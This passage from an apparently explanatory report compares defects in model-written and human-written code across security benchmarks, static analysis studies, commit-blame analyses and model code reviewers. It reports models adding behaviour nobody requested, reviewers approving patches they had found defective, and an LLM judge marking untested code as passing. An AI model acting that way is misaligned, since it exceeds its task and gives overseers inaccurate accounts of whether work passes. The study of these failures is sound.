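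| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | General reminder | 106 of 186 | 22 of 186 |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Agent predicts the weaknesses | 93 of 186 | 27 of 186 |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Weakness named | 103 of 186 | 28 of 186 |

On SusVibes, having the agent predict the weaknesses led to 13 fewer working solutions but 5 more that were both working and secure. Naming the weakness led to only 3 fewer working solutions and 6 more that were both working and secure. Such narrow instructions did not reduce the number of working solutions on BaxBench in this run. But when Farinha had a coding agent write the same 28 applications in another framework, Flask, naming the weaknesses reduced the number that worked from 24 to 18.

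With the manual's requirements, 46 of 59 DualGauge programs passed all the security tests, up from 26. Many of the gains involved local weaknesses. Programs passed 30 of 34 path traversal tests, up from 16, and all 19 cross-site scripting tests, up from 14. Yet the number of programs that passed every functional and security test rose only from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance. These results come from one attempt per task, and the researcher was testing his own tool. A language model judged the DualGauge results, and in two tasks it marked every security test as passed although the code had not run.

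On BaxBench, the manual's requirements caused Claude Opus 4.5 to fail six tasks it had passed without them. Two failures were ordinary defects: a validator that rejected every valid expression, and a call to a library that was not installed. In the other four, the application was stricter than the functional tests allowed. One rejected the test's password, `pass1`, because it required at least eight characters. Another would not start with the 11-character secret the benchmark supplied.

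Farinha argues that such tests penalise good security practice. A minimum password length is sensible, but if the specification does not mention one, the model has added behaviour that nobody requested, much as Codex did when it sorted a parser's flags. The rule does no harm in a new application, but in an existing one it could lock out users whose passwords are too short, so whether it is a defect depends on who already uses the software.

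## How defects in model-written and human-written code differ

Security benchmarks such as BaxBench and SusVibes test only models. Other studies compare model-written code with human-written code, and the model-written code comes out worse in some and better in others. These studies differ in how they chose tasks, determined whether a person or a model wrote the code, adjusted for the amount of code and counted defects. These differences can explain much of the disagreement.

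### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs the same task for both authors, an allowance for size, known authorship, and a way of finding defects that treats both authors alike. Results can mislead when any of these is missing:

- If developers give agents routine changes and keep the difficult ones, agents will seem more careful than they are.
- If one author writes longer code, counts per task and counts per line can favour different authors.
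- If researchers cannot tell who wrote the code, each group contains some of the other's defects.
- If a static analysis rule warns about long functions, it produces more findings for whoever writes longer functions, whether or not they work.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) comes close to meeting the first three conditions. The researchers collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 GitHub projects, and each of three models wrote its own version of every function from the docstring and signature. The study extends *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), which covered only Python and Java.

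The three models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model that varied by language. For Python and Java it was GPT-3.5, which the researchers call ChatGPT, and for C it was the open model gpt-oss-20B. All are old or small by the standards of 2026.

The programmer and the model had only partly the same task, because the programmer knew the whole project, while the model was given a docstring that averaged about 26 tokens in Python. Nobody ran the functions, so the study cannot show which of them work.

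### Sorting findings by the correction they need

Improta and colleagues checked the code with static analysis tools: Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C. To compare the tools' findings, they used Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which Chillarege and colleagues introduced in 1992. ODC describes a defect in several independent ways, including how it was discovered and what effect it has. Improta and colleagues used only the defect type, which depends on the correction the code needs, and kept six of the eight types.

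| ODC type | Correction | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Change how the code sets a value | A variable that the code uses before setting it |
| Algorithm | Rework the computation or the flow of control | A loop that never ends |
| Interface | Change how the function works with other code | A call that omits a required argument |
| Checking | Add or correct a check or error handler | An error handler that does nothing |
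| Timing/Serialization | Correct the order of simultaneous operations | A call that is unsafe when several threads run |
| Function/Class/Object | Reorganise the function or class | A function that reuses the name of an outer variable |

The two omitted defect types cover documentation and how a program is built and packaged. Omitting the second probably hides most cases where a model invents a package.

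One researcher assigned all 834 rules to ODC types, and two others reviewed the assignments. The assignments are not fully consistent across languages. An unused parameter counts as an Assignment finding in Python but as a Function/Class/Object finding in C, so a difference between two languages' ODC profiles may come from the mapping. The Algorithm type also includes Java methods with too many branches, which may still work correctly.

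### Leading findings by author

The most frequent finding for each author was as follows:

| Language | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Use of another object's internal members | Unused parameter | Unused parameter | Unused parameter |
| Java | Too many branches | Printing to the console | Field that could be constant | Unused parameter |
| C | Parameters that are easy to swap | Parameters that are easy to swap | Unused parameter | Parameters that are easy to swap |

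Improta and colleagues conclude that human code has the problems of mature projects, such as complicated control flow, while model code has simpler, repetitive ones. Unused parameters are the clearest example. Pylint found about 27,000 in the human-written Python functions, 33,000 in ChatGPT's, 112,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 in Qwen's. In C, they made up 7.8% of the findings in human code and 11.8% to 31.5% in model code.

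The experiment's design may have contributed to this, because the researchers copied each signature from the human-written function into the prompt. The programmer knew what every parameter was for, but the docstring may not have explained it. A model that keeps the signature but can't infer a parameter's purpose will leave that parameter unused.

The most common finding in C depends only on a function's signature. Clang-Tidy flags neighbouring parameters of the same type because a caller could pass them in the wrong order. When a model follows the instruction to keep the signature, its code gets the same finding as the programmer's. This check accounts for 96.2% of Interface findings in human C code and 94.1% in gpt-oss's, so the similarity between them is weak evidence of how either one writes code.

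### Shorter and more regular code

Human-written functions averaged 12.8 lines in Python, 14.1 in Java and 26.4 in C, compared with 6.6, 7.8 and 11.4 on average across the three models. The models' functions also had about 40% to 45% fewer independent paths, a measure of how much the code branches.

Improta and colleagues suggest that the missing lines handle errors and edge cases and check parameters. This fits the defects described earlier, but the researchers did not measure what the missing lines do. A human-written function may also do things not described in its docstring, in which case the model left out nothing it was asked for. The models' code scored better on a widely used maintainability index in every language, but the index's formula rewards short functions, so the scores reflect the same difference in size.

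To measure regularity, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor on each author's code to predict the next token from the few before it. Its predictions are better when the code is more regular. The researchers measured its uncertainty in bits per token, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely choices.

With the original names in place, ChatGPT's Python was slightly less predictable than human Python, with 5.26 bits of uncertainty against 5.06. When the researchers replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder such as "variable" or "function", human code became the least predictable in all three languages. In Python, it had about 0.95 bits, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the models. ChatGPT chose varied names but arranged its code in more uniform patterns than people did.

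Model-written code also resembled other models' code more than human code. Token predictors trained on Python from any one of the three models had a perplexity of about 88 on human code, meaning that predicting a token was, on average, as hard as picking from 88 equally likely options. The predictor trained on ChatGPT's code had a perplexity of 38 on other code from ChatGPT.

### How one rule changes the result in Python

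Pylint reported 429,247 findings in the human Python functions and 185,110 in ChatGPT's, or 1.50 and 0.65 per function. An allowance for size narrows the gap. The 285,249 human functions contain about 3.64 million lines and ChatGPT's about 1.94 million, which gives

- people: 429,247 / 3,640 ≈ 118 findings per thousand lines
- ChatGPT: 185,110 / 1,940 ≈ 95 findings per thousand lines

These figures are approximate because the average lengths exclude functions that the tools could not parse.

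Nearly half of the human findings, 202,259, come from a single rule called "protected-access". Python programmers put an underscore before a name that is meant for internal use, as in `cache._entries`, and Pylint reports code that uses such a name from outside the class. ChatGPT's functions have only about 7,000 of these findings. Without the rule, the result reverses:

| Findings in Python | People | ChatGPT |
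|---|---|---|
| Per function | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Per function, without protected-access | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Per thousand lines | 118 | 95 |
| Per thousand lines, without protected-access | 62 | 92 |

There are good reasons to remove the rule. Improta and colleagues point out that such access is common in open-source projects and often intentional. A model given only a docstring is also unlikely to break the rule, because nothing in its input shows that `_entries` exists.

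Some of these findings may even be artifacts of the experiment. Pylint allows a method to read its own `self._entries` inside its class, but flags the same code when the method stands alone in a file. The researchers wrapped each Java method in a small class before checking it, but they don't describe doing the same for Python.

They argue that false alarms do not affect their comparisons, because a rule that produces many false alarms does so for every author and the errors cancel out. They acknowledge that the protected-access rule is an exception, and it is large enough to determine which author looks better. Errors cancel only if both authors have equal opportunity to trigger the rule, and authors with different knowledge of the project do not.

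Someone could get a preferred result by choosing which rules to remove. However, ChatGPT's code still has the higher density when unused parameters are also excluded, with about 75 findings per thousand lines compared with about 55 for human-written code. A total over 350 rules depends on which rules the tool's makers happened to write, so differences in particular findings are more informative.

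In the other languages, the ranking depends on whether findings are counted per function or per line. Qwen's Java functions had 0.56 findings each and human-written ones had 0.91, but Qwen had about 81 findings per thousand lines and people had 65. In C, gpt-oss had fewer findings per function than people (0.68 versus 0.80) but more per thousand lines (47 versus 30). Counting per function is fair if the shorter function does the whole job, but not if it has fewer findings because it leaves out part of the work. DeepSeek-Coder returned no code for 19,612 Python functions, so there was nothing in them for a tool to flag.

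The comparison also depends on whether a study counts findings or defective functions, meaning those with at least one finding. Cotroneo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models averaged about 22,000 more defective Java functions than people. Yet the average model had fewer Java findings in total, because human findings were concentrated in fewer functions. DeepSeek-Coder largely drives the 22,000 figure, and Qwen had about 16,000 fewer defective functions than people.

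### Security findings in C

For security, the researchers used another static analysis tool, Semgrep, which rates the severity of each finding. In Java, it reported 889 high-severity findings for people and 1,409 for Qwen. ChatGPT had 7.3 times as many as people and DeepSeek-Coder 10.9 times as many. Models also had more of them in Python. In C, however, people had the most:

| Author of the C code | High-severity findings | Per thousand lines |
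|---|---|---|
| People | 13,565 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5,941 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 6,580 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11,491 | 5.8 |

Improta and colleagues attribute the reversal to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. These made up half of the security findings in human-written C code (29,164 cases), and every model had fewer. They conclude that generated code needs a separate security assessment for each language.

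The last column of the table, calculated from their counts and average function lengths, weakens this conclusion. Human C functions are about twice as long as those of gpt-oss and Qwen and almost four times as long as DeepSeek-Coder's. Per thousand lines, only gpt-oss still has fewer high-severity findings than the human code, and all three models have more buffer overflow findings. The models' advantage in C therefore comes largely from writing less code. Semgrep also cannot report defects in code it cannot parse, and 16% of Qwen's C output was empty or invalid.

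Some risks in C were more numerous in model-written code even before adjusting for code size. Semgrep reported 3,089 race conditions (where the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations) in the human-written functions, compared with 5,231 in gpt-oss's and 6,593 in DeepSeek-Coder's, although these models wrote far fewer lines.

### A newer model on difficult tasks

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 200 tasks in each language. Its functions were much closer in length to the human ones, at 99% of the human average in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, so models do not always write very short functions. When lengths are similar, it also matters less whether defects are counted per function or per line.

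The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding.

| Language | Defect findings: people | Defect findings: Claude | Security findings: people | Security findings: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's code had 933 defect findings in total and the human-written code had 947, with a similar mix of ODC types. The security difference was statistically clear only in Python, where Claude's code had 26 findings for command injection, which lets an attacker run operating system commands, and the human-written code had 8.

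These percentages do not measure how common defects are in Claude's ordinary output. The researchers chose tasks on which at least two of the older models had each produced three or more findings and shared a type of finding, but they did not require the human version to have any findings. If Claude shares weaknesses with the older models, this selection makes it look worse compared with people than a random choice of tasks would.

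### Review comments and blamed lines

The functions in these experiments never went through review, and the models' versions were never merged. Two analyses of AI-assisted changes proposed or merged in real projects reach opposite conclusions.

CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, compared 320 pull requests that it labelled as AI co-authored with 150 that it treated as human-written. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, CodeRabbit's tool found an average of 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one. Logic and correctness issues were about 75% more common in the AI pull requests, gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common, and readability issues were more than three times as common. The human pull requests had more spelling errors.

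Help Net Security also describes the AI changes as more severe, because critical issues rose from 240 per hundred human pull requests to 341 per hundred AI ones. But critical issues fell as a share of all issues, from 37% to 31%. The average human pull request would also contain more than two critical issues, which suggests that the tool's definition of "critical" is broad. These issues are comments from a review tool, not confirmed defects, and they come from a company that benefits if AI-written code seems to need more review.

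The opposite result comes from *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, posted by swatiahuja. It covers 112,382 commits in 28 public projects during the first year in which coding agents contributed to them, and uses a method called SZZ after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. SZZ works backwards from repairs:

1. Find the commits that fix defects.
2. Take the lines that each fix changed.
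3. Use `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the old version of those lines came from.
4. Label that earlier commit as the one that introduced the defect.

Suppose a commit in March adds the line `return items[-n:]`, which returns the whole list when `n` is zero. In June, someone replaces the line to handle zero correctly. SZZ identifies the March commit as the source of the bug because it added the line that was replaced.

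The analysis then estimated how authorship relates to the odds of introducing a defect, adjusting for lines added and deleted, the number of files changed and the project. For developer-steered agents such as Claude Code, the odds were 0.57 times those for people (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.76). If 20% of comparable human commits introduced a defect, about 12% of these agents' commits would. For agents working nearly alone, the ratio was 0.75 (0.43 to 0.95). That interval is oddly lopsided for this kind of model, so one of its numbers may be wrong.

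SZZ misses some defects in ways that could make agents' code look less defective than it is. If the June fix had kept the old line and added a check for zero above it, the basic method would have had no old line to trace. It therefore misses many omitted checks, which may be a particular weakness of models. It also counts only defects that someone has already fixed. If agents' share of the work grew during the year, their commits are newer on average, so there has been less time to find and fix their defects.

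The usual method is also biased because it does not count a fix as the source of a new defect, and agents make a disproportionate share of the fixes. The analysis that swatiahuja posted includes a stricter variant to correct for this, and the ratios above are good evidence only if they hold under that variant.

Differences in pull request size could explain part of the conflict with CodeRabbit. Its figures are averages per pull request, so they would be higher if the AI pull requests were larger, whereas the commit analysis compares changes of similar size. The two analyses also cover different stages, since CodeRabbit's tool comments on proposed changes and SZZ traces defects that remained after a change was merged. Both results can be true if reviewers make authors fix the problems in AI-written changes before merging them.

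Agents may also have lower odds because developers give them safer work. Neither analysis has a person and an agent make the same change. Adjusting for size does not correct for this, because twenty lines of routine test code carry less risk than twenty lines that coordinate several threads.

### When researchers have to guess the author

The commit analysis identified agents by traces such as account names, co-author lines and branch names. Reviewers checked 124 commits and found that the labels were right 96.2% of the time, so commits labelled as agents' work usually are. The check did not measure how many commits labelled as human contain code that a developer copied from a chat window. Such code makes the two groups more alike, so the true difference, in either direction, could be larger than the estimate.

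Other researchers have tried to recognise model-written code from the code itself. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, applied the detector DetectCodeGPT to eight projects. The detector inserts random spaces and line breaks into the code and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to it, on the theory that the drop is larger for generated code than for human-written code.

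The detector flagged 82.16% of the code in Google's go-github project as AI-written in October 2021, when coding assistants had barely become available. By 2025 the share had fallen to 69.62%, even though developers were using AI more. In most of the projects, the largest share of flagged code was in tests, which people also write in repetitive patterns. The detector therefore probably responds to repetitive code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

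Ji and colleagues warn that their figures describe the detector's output, not the actual use of models. They also ran the detector on files with known defects, and it flagged 10.79% of those from a public vulnerability database and 5.56% of those from an automated testing project. They call this a small percentage, but it is not a defect rate, and its meaning depends on how often the detector flags comparable files overall. Flagged code has about half its expected share of the database's vulnerabilities if that overall rate is 20%, and about twice its share if the rate is 5%. Even a corrected figure might compare repetitive code with varied code instead of models with people, because the detector picks out regular code.

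The same uncertainty affects *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao and colleagues, 2026). According to Improta and colleagues, the study infers which code is AI-generated by combining simple filters with a language model's judgment, then counts issues per thousand lines in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. This rate adjusts for code size, but the study has no human version of the same function for comparison. It also leaves out C, where memory errors make up a large share of human mistakes.

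### Fewer findings, more wrong answers

One of the most favourable results for models comes from short programming problems. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compared human solutions to contest and interview questions with GPT-4o's. The model answered from the question alone, with human solutions to the same question in the prompt, or after further training on 240 questions and answers. The researchers counted the issues that SonarQube, a static analysis tool, classifies as bugs.

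The human solutions contained 89% of the bugs on introductory questions, 83% on interview questions and 95% on competition questions. The paper calls these percentages bug rates, but they are shares of all the bugs found, because at each level they add up to 100% across the human solutions and the three sets of GPT-4o solutions. These shares depend partly on how many solutions each set contains, and the further-trained model answered only 480 questions from a collection of 10,000.

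The researchers also ran 15 solutions of each kind. All 15 human solutions were correct, as expected, since they came from a collection of working answers. GPT-4o solved 8 from the question alone, 13 when given human solutions, and 7 after further training. The further-trained model produced the fewest SonarQube issues overall but also the lowest share of correct programs. The sample is small, but the failures were basic. Some programs crashed on a test input, and others printed the wrong result.

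SonarQube did not run the programs, so it could miss both kinds of failure. Its severity ratings also have little to do with correctness. In an example from Santa Molison and colleagues, it rated an issue in a human solution as critical because the program imported everything from a standard Python module and used none of it.

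## What automated checks catch and miss

Static analysis tools such as SonarQube and Pylint usually have no access to the request behind the code. The defects they can find depend on whether they check types, apply pattern rules, or trace untrusted data to a dangerous operation. Language models can also review code, and they can read the request as well.

### Three kinds of static analysis

This function has the SQL injection weakness described earlier:

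```python
def find_notes(request: Request, db: Connection):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT text FROM notes WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

A type checker works out what kind of value each name holds and whether each operation allows it. Here, the web framework declares that request arguments are text, so `name` is text, and so is `query`, which joins text to text. `Connection` declares that `execute` accepts text, so the checker reports nothing. It would report an invented call such as `db.run_query(query)`, because `Connection` has no such method. If the programmer had not declared the type of `db`, however, a Python type checker would normally accept that call too.

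Tools that use pattern rules convert the code into a tree, in which an addition, for example, has its two operands as branches. They then search the tree for shapes that their rules describe. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Bandit builds such a tree for Python programs and runs security plugins on it, while Semgrep's rules follow the syntax of the source code. A rule for SQL injection might look for a string that begins with `SELECT` and is joined to something else with a plus sign. It would flag a line that adds user input to such a string, but it would also flag a harmless line that joins two fixed strings, and it would miss an unsafe query built in a way the rule doesn't cover.

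Data tracing, also called taint analysis, follows values through the program. CodeQL, for example, converts source code into a database that includes data flow graphs and then runs queries on it, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains. For the function above, the steps are:

1. Mark `request.args["name"]` as untrusted, because web requests are on the tool's list of sources.
2. Follow the value into `name` and from there into `query`.
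3. Find that `query` reaches `db.execute`, which is on the list of dangerous operations, or sinks.
4. Report a finding, unless a step along the way makes the value safe, such as converting it to a whole number.

The result depends on the two lists. If the program received the name from a message queue that is not on the list of sources, the tool would not mark the name as untrusted. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* cites research in which even a mature tool missed weaknesses and raised false alarms because fixed lists do not account for what an application does.

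### Which check can see which defect

| Defect | Check able to see it | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function or parameter | Type checking | Calls on objects whose type the checker does not know |
| Invented package | Looking up or installing the package | A name that someone has since registered |
| Error handler that hides failures | Pattern rules | Handlers in a form the rules do not describe |
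| Hard-coded password or outdated hash function | Pattern rules | Weaknesses for which nobody has written a rule |
| SQL injection or path traversal | Data tracing | Sources and sinks missing from the lists |
| Missing authorisation or flawed business logic | Tests or exploits based on the application's own rules | Rules that nobody has written down |
| Missed edge case | A test with that input, or sometimes type checking if the case is an empty value | Inputs that nobody tries |
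| Repeated human mistake, such as `p1` for `p2` | A test in which the two values differ | Code that no test runs |
| Plausible but wrong patch | Stronger tests, or a reviewer who reads the issue report | Behaviour that neither of them considers |
| Misread specification or unrequested behaviour | Tests or a reviewer based on the specification | Anything the specification leaves open |

A function that multiplies all the digits of a number is correct if the specification calls for that product, but defective if it calls for the product of only the odd digits. A tool that receives only the code will produce the same report in both cases. More rules would not help, because the missing information is not in the code. Type declarations do record a small part of the specification, such as whether a function returns a number or text, but a model that misreads the request may write declarations that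 match its misreading.

### Accuracy on model-written code

To score a tool, researchers need to know which programs are vulnerable. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had one reviewer label 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, each designed to provoke a particular weakness. A second reviewer independently labelled 108 of the programs. GPT-4o had criticised and revised its code before the reviewers saw it, but 39% of the programs still had the targeted weakness.

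| Tool | Vulnerable programs that it flagged | Flagged programs that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools agreeing | 30% | 76% |

These figures imply that the two tools together missed about 42% of the vulnerable programs. Requiring both tools to flag a program reduces false alarms but raises the share missed to 70%.

Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%. But it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones, so its errors nearly cancelled out. CodeQL classified 80% as secure, and a study that relied on it alone would have reported about half the true rate of vulnerable code. Calculations from the table show that Semgrep classified about 63% of the programs correctly and CodeQL about 68%, compared with 61% for calling every program secure. (The paper gives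 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, but the CodeQL figure does not match its table.)

One program that neither tool flagged was supposed to redirect users only to pages on example.com. It checked the address against a text pattern but never checked which server the address led to. An attacker could use `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to evil.com because the "example.com" before the @ sign is treated as a username.

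The choice of tool also affects how secure a model appears. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports that CodeQL gave every tested model a security score of nearly 100%, while two other tools, Bearer and Bandit, gave lower scores. A manual check of 44 samples found that each tool missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them.

Working exploits are stronger evidence of weaknesses than labels. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) used them to test programs that had passed static analysis. Bandit and Semgrep reported nothing for 654 of 1,355 Python files. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then searched those 654 files and found 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 of them. The same model wrote attacks and ran them in isolated containers. Each suspected weakness was judged five times and had to be confirmed at least three times. This confirmed weaknesses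 in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654.

Of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, 106 came from a collection built around risky and adversarial scenarios, so the 12.7% rate is not an estimate for ordinary generated code. Only 12 came from the one collection, out of three, that the paper describes as model-generated. The rate could also be too low for these files, because the researchers attacked only weaknesses that the model had flagged.

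In 15 of the cases the tools missed, the code used a predictable random number generator where security required an unpredictable one. Neither tool reported that weakness under its own CWE number anywhere in the 1,355 files. The tools reported some path traversal weaknesses, but the researchers confirmed seven more in files that had passed. So the tools missed some weaknesses because they had no effective rule for them, and others because the rule did not match the particular code.

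Static analysis is still worth running because it is fast. The two tools checked all 1,355 files in 77 seconds, while the model took about 29 hours to search for weaknesses and attack them.

### Do passing tests predict fewer findings?

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks and checked them with about 550 SonarQube rules. They also ran tests on the programs from two of their three benchmarks. They found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the quality of its code. However, their own counts show a clear relationship, whose direction depends on how one adjusts for the amount of code:

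| Model | Tests passed | Findings per task | Findings per thousand lines | "Bug" findings per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 1.63 | 19.5 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 1.48 | 22.8 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 1.23 | 26.1 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 1.16 | 26.2 | 2.02 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 0.88 | 32.5 | 2.05 |

Models that passed more tests had more findings per task but fewer per line, because they wrote longer programs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about three times as much code as OpenCoder-8B for the same tasks. With only five models, either pattern could be a coincidence.

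Sabra and colleagues emphasise "issues per passing task", which divides all findings, including those in failing and untested programs, by an estimate of how many tasks the model solved. Despite its name, the measure isn't limited to findings in code that passed its tests, so it doesn't show whether passing programs have fewer findings than failing ones.

The study gives examples of defects that ordinary tests are unlikely to expose. SonarQube reported 54 places where Claude Sonnet 4's code failed to close a resource such as a file or network connection. A program with this defect can pass every short test and then run out of connections after hours of use. However, about nine in ten findings concern maintainability rather than wrong behaviour. All three researchers work for Sonar, the company that makes SonarQube.

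### Are the tools worse on model-written code?

None of the studies cited here measures a tool's accuracy on model-written and human-written code with comparable defects. Firouzi and Ghafari included no human-written programs, and the studies in the previous section that compared findings in model-written and human-written code did not check which findings were correct.

Scores from separate benchmarks cannot answer the question. In *QASecClaw* (2026), Semgrep scored 78% on 2,740 labelled Java test cases, measured by F1, which combines the two columns of the accuracy table above. The F1 score on GPT-4o's Python programs is 53%. But the two collections differ in language and mix of weaknesses, and the Java cases come from a benchmark for testing security tools.

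Automated checks may work about equally well on human and model code for some defects, but differ more for others. If a model copies a common human mistake, an existing rule should detect it in both. But when a model revises its own code for security, as GPT-4o did in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, it may remove the obvious weaknesses and leave mostly ones that rules miss. To test this, researchers could take the paired functions that Improta and colleagues collected, have people label the real defects in both versions, and compare how many the tools find.

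### Models as reviewers

A model reviewer can compare code with its specification. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Models can also check the findings of other tools. In *QASecClaw*, a model reviewed each Semgrep finding alongside the surrounding code. This cut false alarms from 560 to 64, while the share of vulnerabilities detected fell by only 3.1%.

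Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether 492 solutions to HumanEval problems, written by three AI tools from early 2023, were correct. The benchmark's tests showed that 258 were not. When the models were given the problem description, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the test results 68.5% of the time and Gemini's 63.9%. Without the description, Gemini's rate fell to 55.6%, not far above the 52.4% it would have reached by rejecting every solution.

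GPT-4o also rejected a lot of correct code. It approved only 42% of HumanEval's 164 human-written reference solutions and rejected about 95. Liu and colleagues had found defects in 18 of the 164, so GPT-4o wrongly rejected more than 70 others even if it recognised all 18. Gemini approved 67% of the reference solutions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* describes a similar false alarm, in which a model reported a logging problem in code that did no logging.

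Newer reviewers that can run code raise fewer false alarms but still approve many wrong patches. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the 90 Django patches described earlier, of which the researchers judged 55 wrong and 35 correct. Each model received the issue report and the project with the patch applied, and could read files and write and run its own tests. It had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the stronger SWE-ABS tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

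| Reviewer | False acceptance rate, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. If about one in six incoming patches is wrong, as the SWE-ABS tests suggest for Django, 83.3% are correct before review, and 91.2% of the patches Opus accepts at high effort would be correct.

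Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect and still approved the patch. The prompt told reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so they may have decided that the issue did not require the behaviour in question. They may sometimes have been right, because 32 of the wrong patches failed tests that may be stricter than the issue report. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35%. With so few patches left, the advantage of high effort over low is no longer statistically clear.

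The rejections of correct patches are also less serious errors than they seem. In 18 of the 27 cases, the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has. A team might want to know about such a defect, even though the developers had accepted it.

Remembering the official fix did not make Opus a better reviewer. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue. When its memory of a fix seemed to decide the review, it accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%), compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in other reviews. Opus may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the issues it remembered may also have been harder to review.

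All the patches come from one project, and only the Opus part of the study followed a publicly registered plan. Two of the three researchers work on software that uses a model to review code changes in this way. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, drafted the paper and judged whether each issue required the tested behaviour. The researchers reviewed the text and the analysis, but nobody manually checked those judgments or the classification of what the reviews said.

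### Do related models miss the same defects?

If the model that wrote the code misunderstood the specification, a reviewing model with similar training might misunderstand it in the same way and approve the code. Many teams use one product to both write and review code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI product had reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, although the underlying model may have differed. Three of the four products that did both left more comments on their own pull requests than on other products', but the effect was small, and the number of comments does not measure how many defects a reviewer missed.

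Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that related models miss the same wrong patches. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort failed to reject 26 and Haiku at high effort failed to reject 28. They had 21 misses in common, compared with about 13 expected if their misses were unrelated. Across all nine settings, differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in whether reviewers caught a wrong patch, while the model and effort setting explained 5%.

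This overlap does not prove that the models share a blind spot, because some patches may be difficult for any reviewer and some may not violate the issue report. All three reviewers belong to the same model family, so the study cannot show whether an unrelated model would have caught the patches they missed.

A check can also wrongly confirm a suspected defect when it shares the tendencies of the tool that flagged it. Pourleyli and colleagues used the same model to flag possible weaknesses and to verify them, and it confirmed all 29 suspected cases in two categories of weak random numbers. They warn that the model may have been repeating its own reasoning, since the verification often showed only that the random number generator was not designed for security.

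A model can often detect defects in its own code when given a different task, such as reviewing it. Agents did this in an experiment by Sun and colleagues when they reviewed their own vulnerable functions. They may have missed the remaining weaknesses because of a blind spot for their own code or just because those functions were difficult to review. The reported result doesn't show which, since it doesn't include a review of the same functions by an unrelated model.

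Researchers could separate these explanations by having two unrelated models write code for the same tasks, then having each model review both sets of programs. Because one model may be the better reviewer, they would need to check whether each model does worse at reviewing its own code than the other model's results would predict.

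## Why model defects might be harder or easier to see

Automated checks miss many defects that depend on the specification, so a human reviewer often has the last chance to find them. Model-written code could make this harder for different reasons:

- The same defect may be harder to see in model-written code.
- Models may produce a mix of defects that is harder to see.
- Reviewers may have less time and background information for each line.

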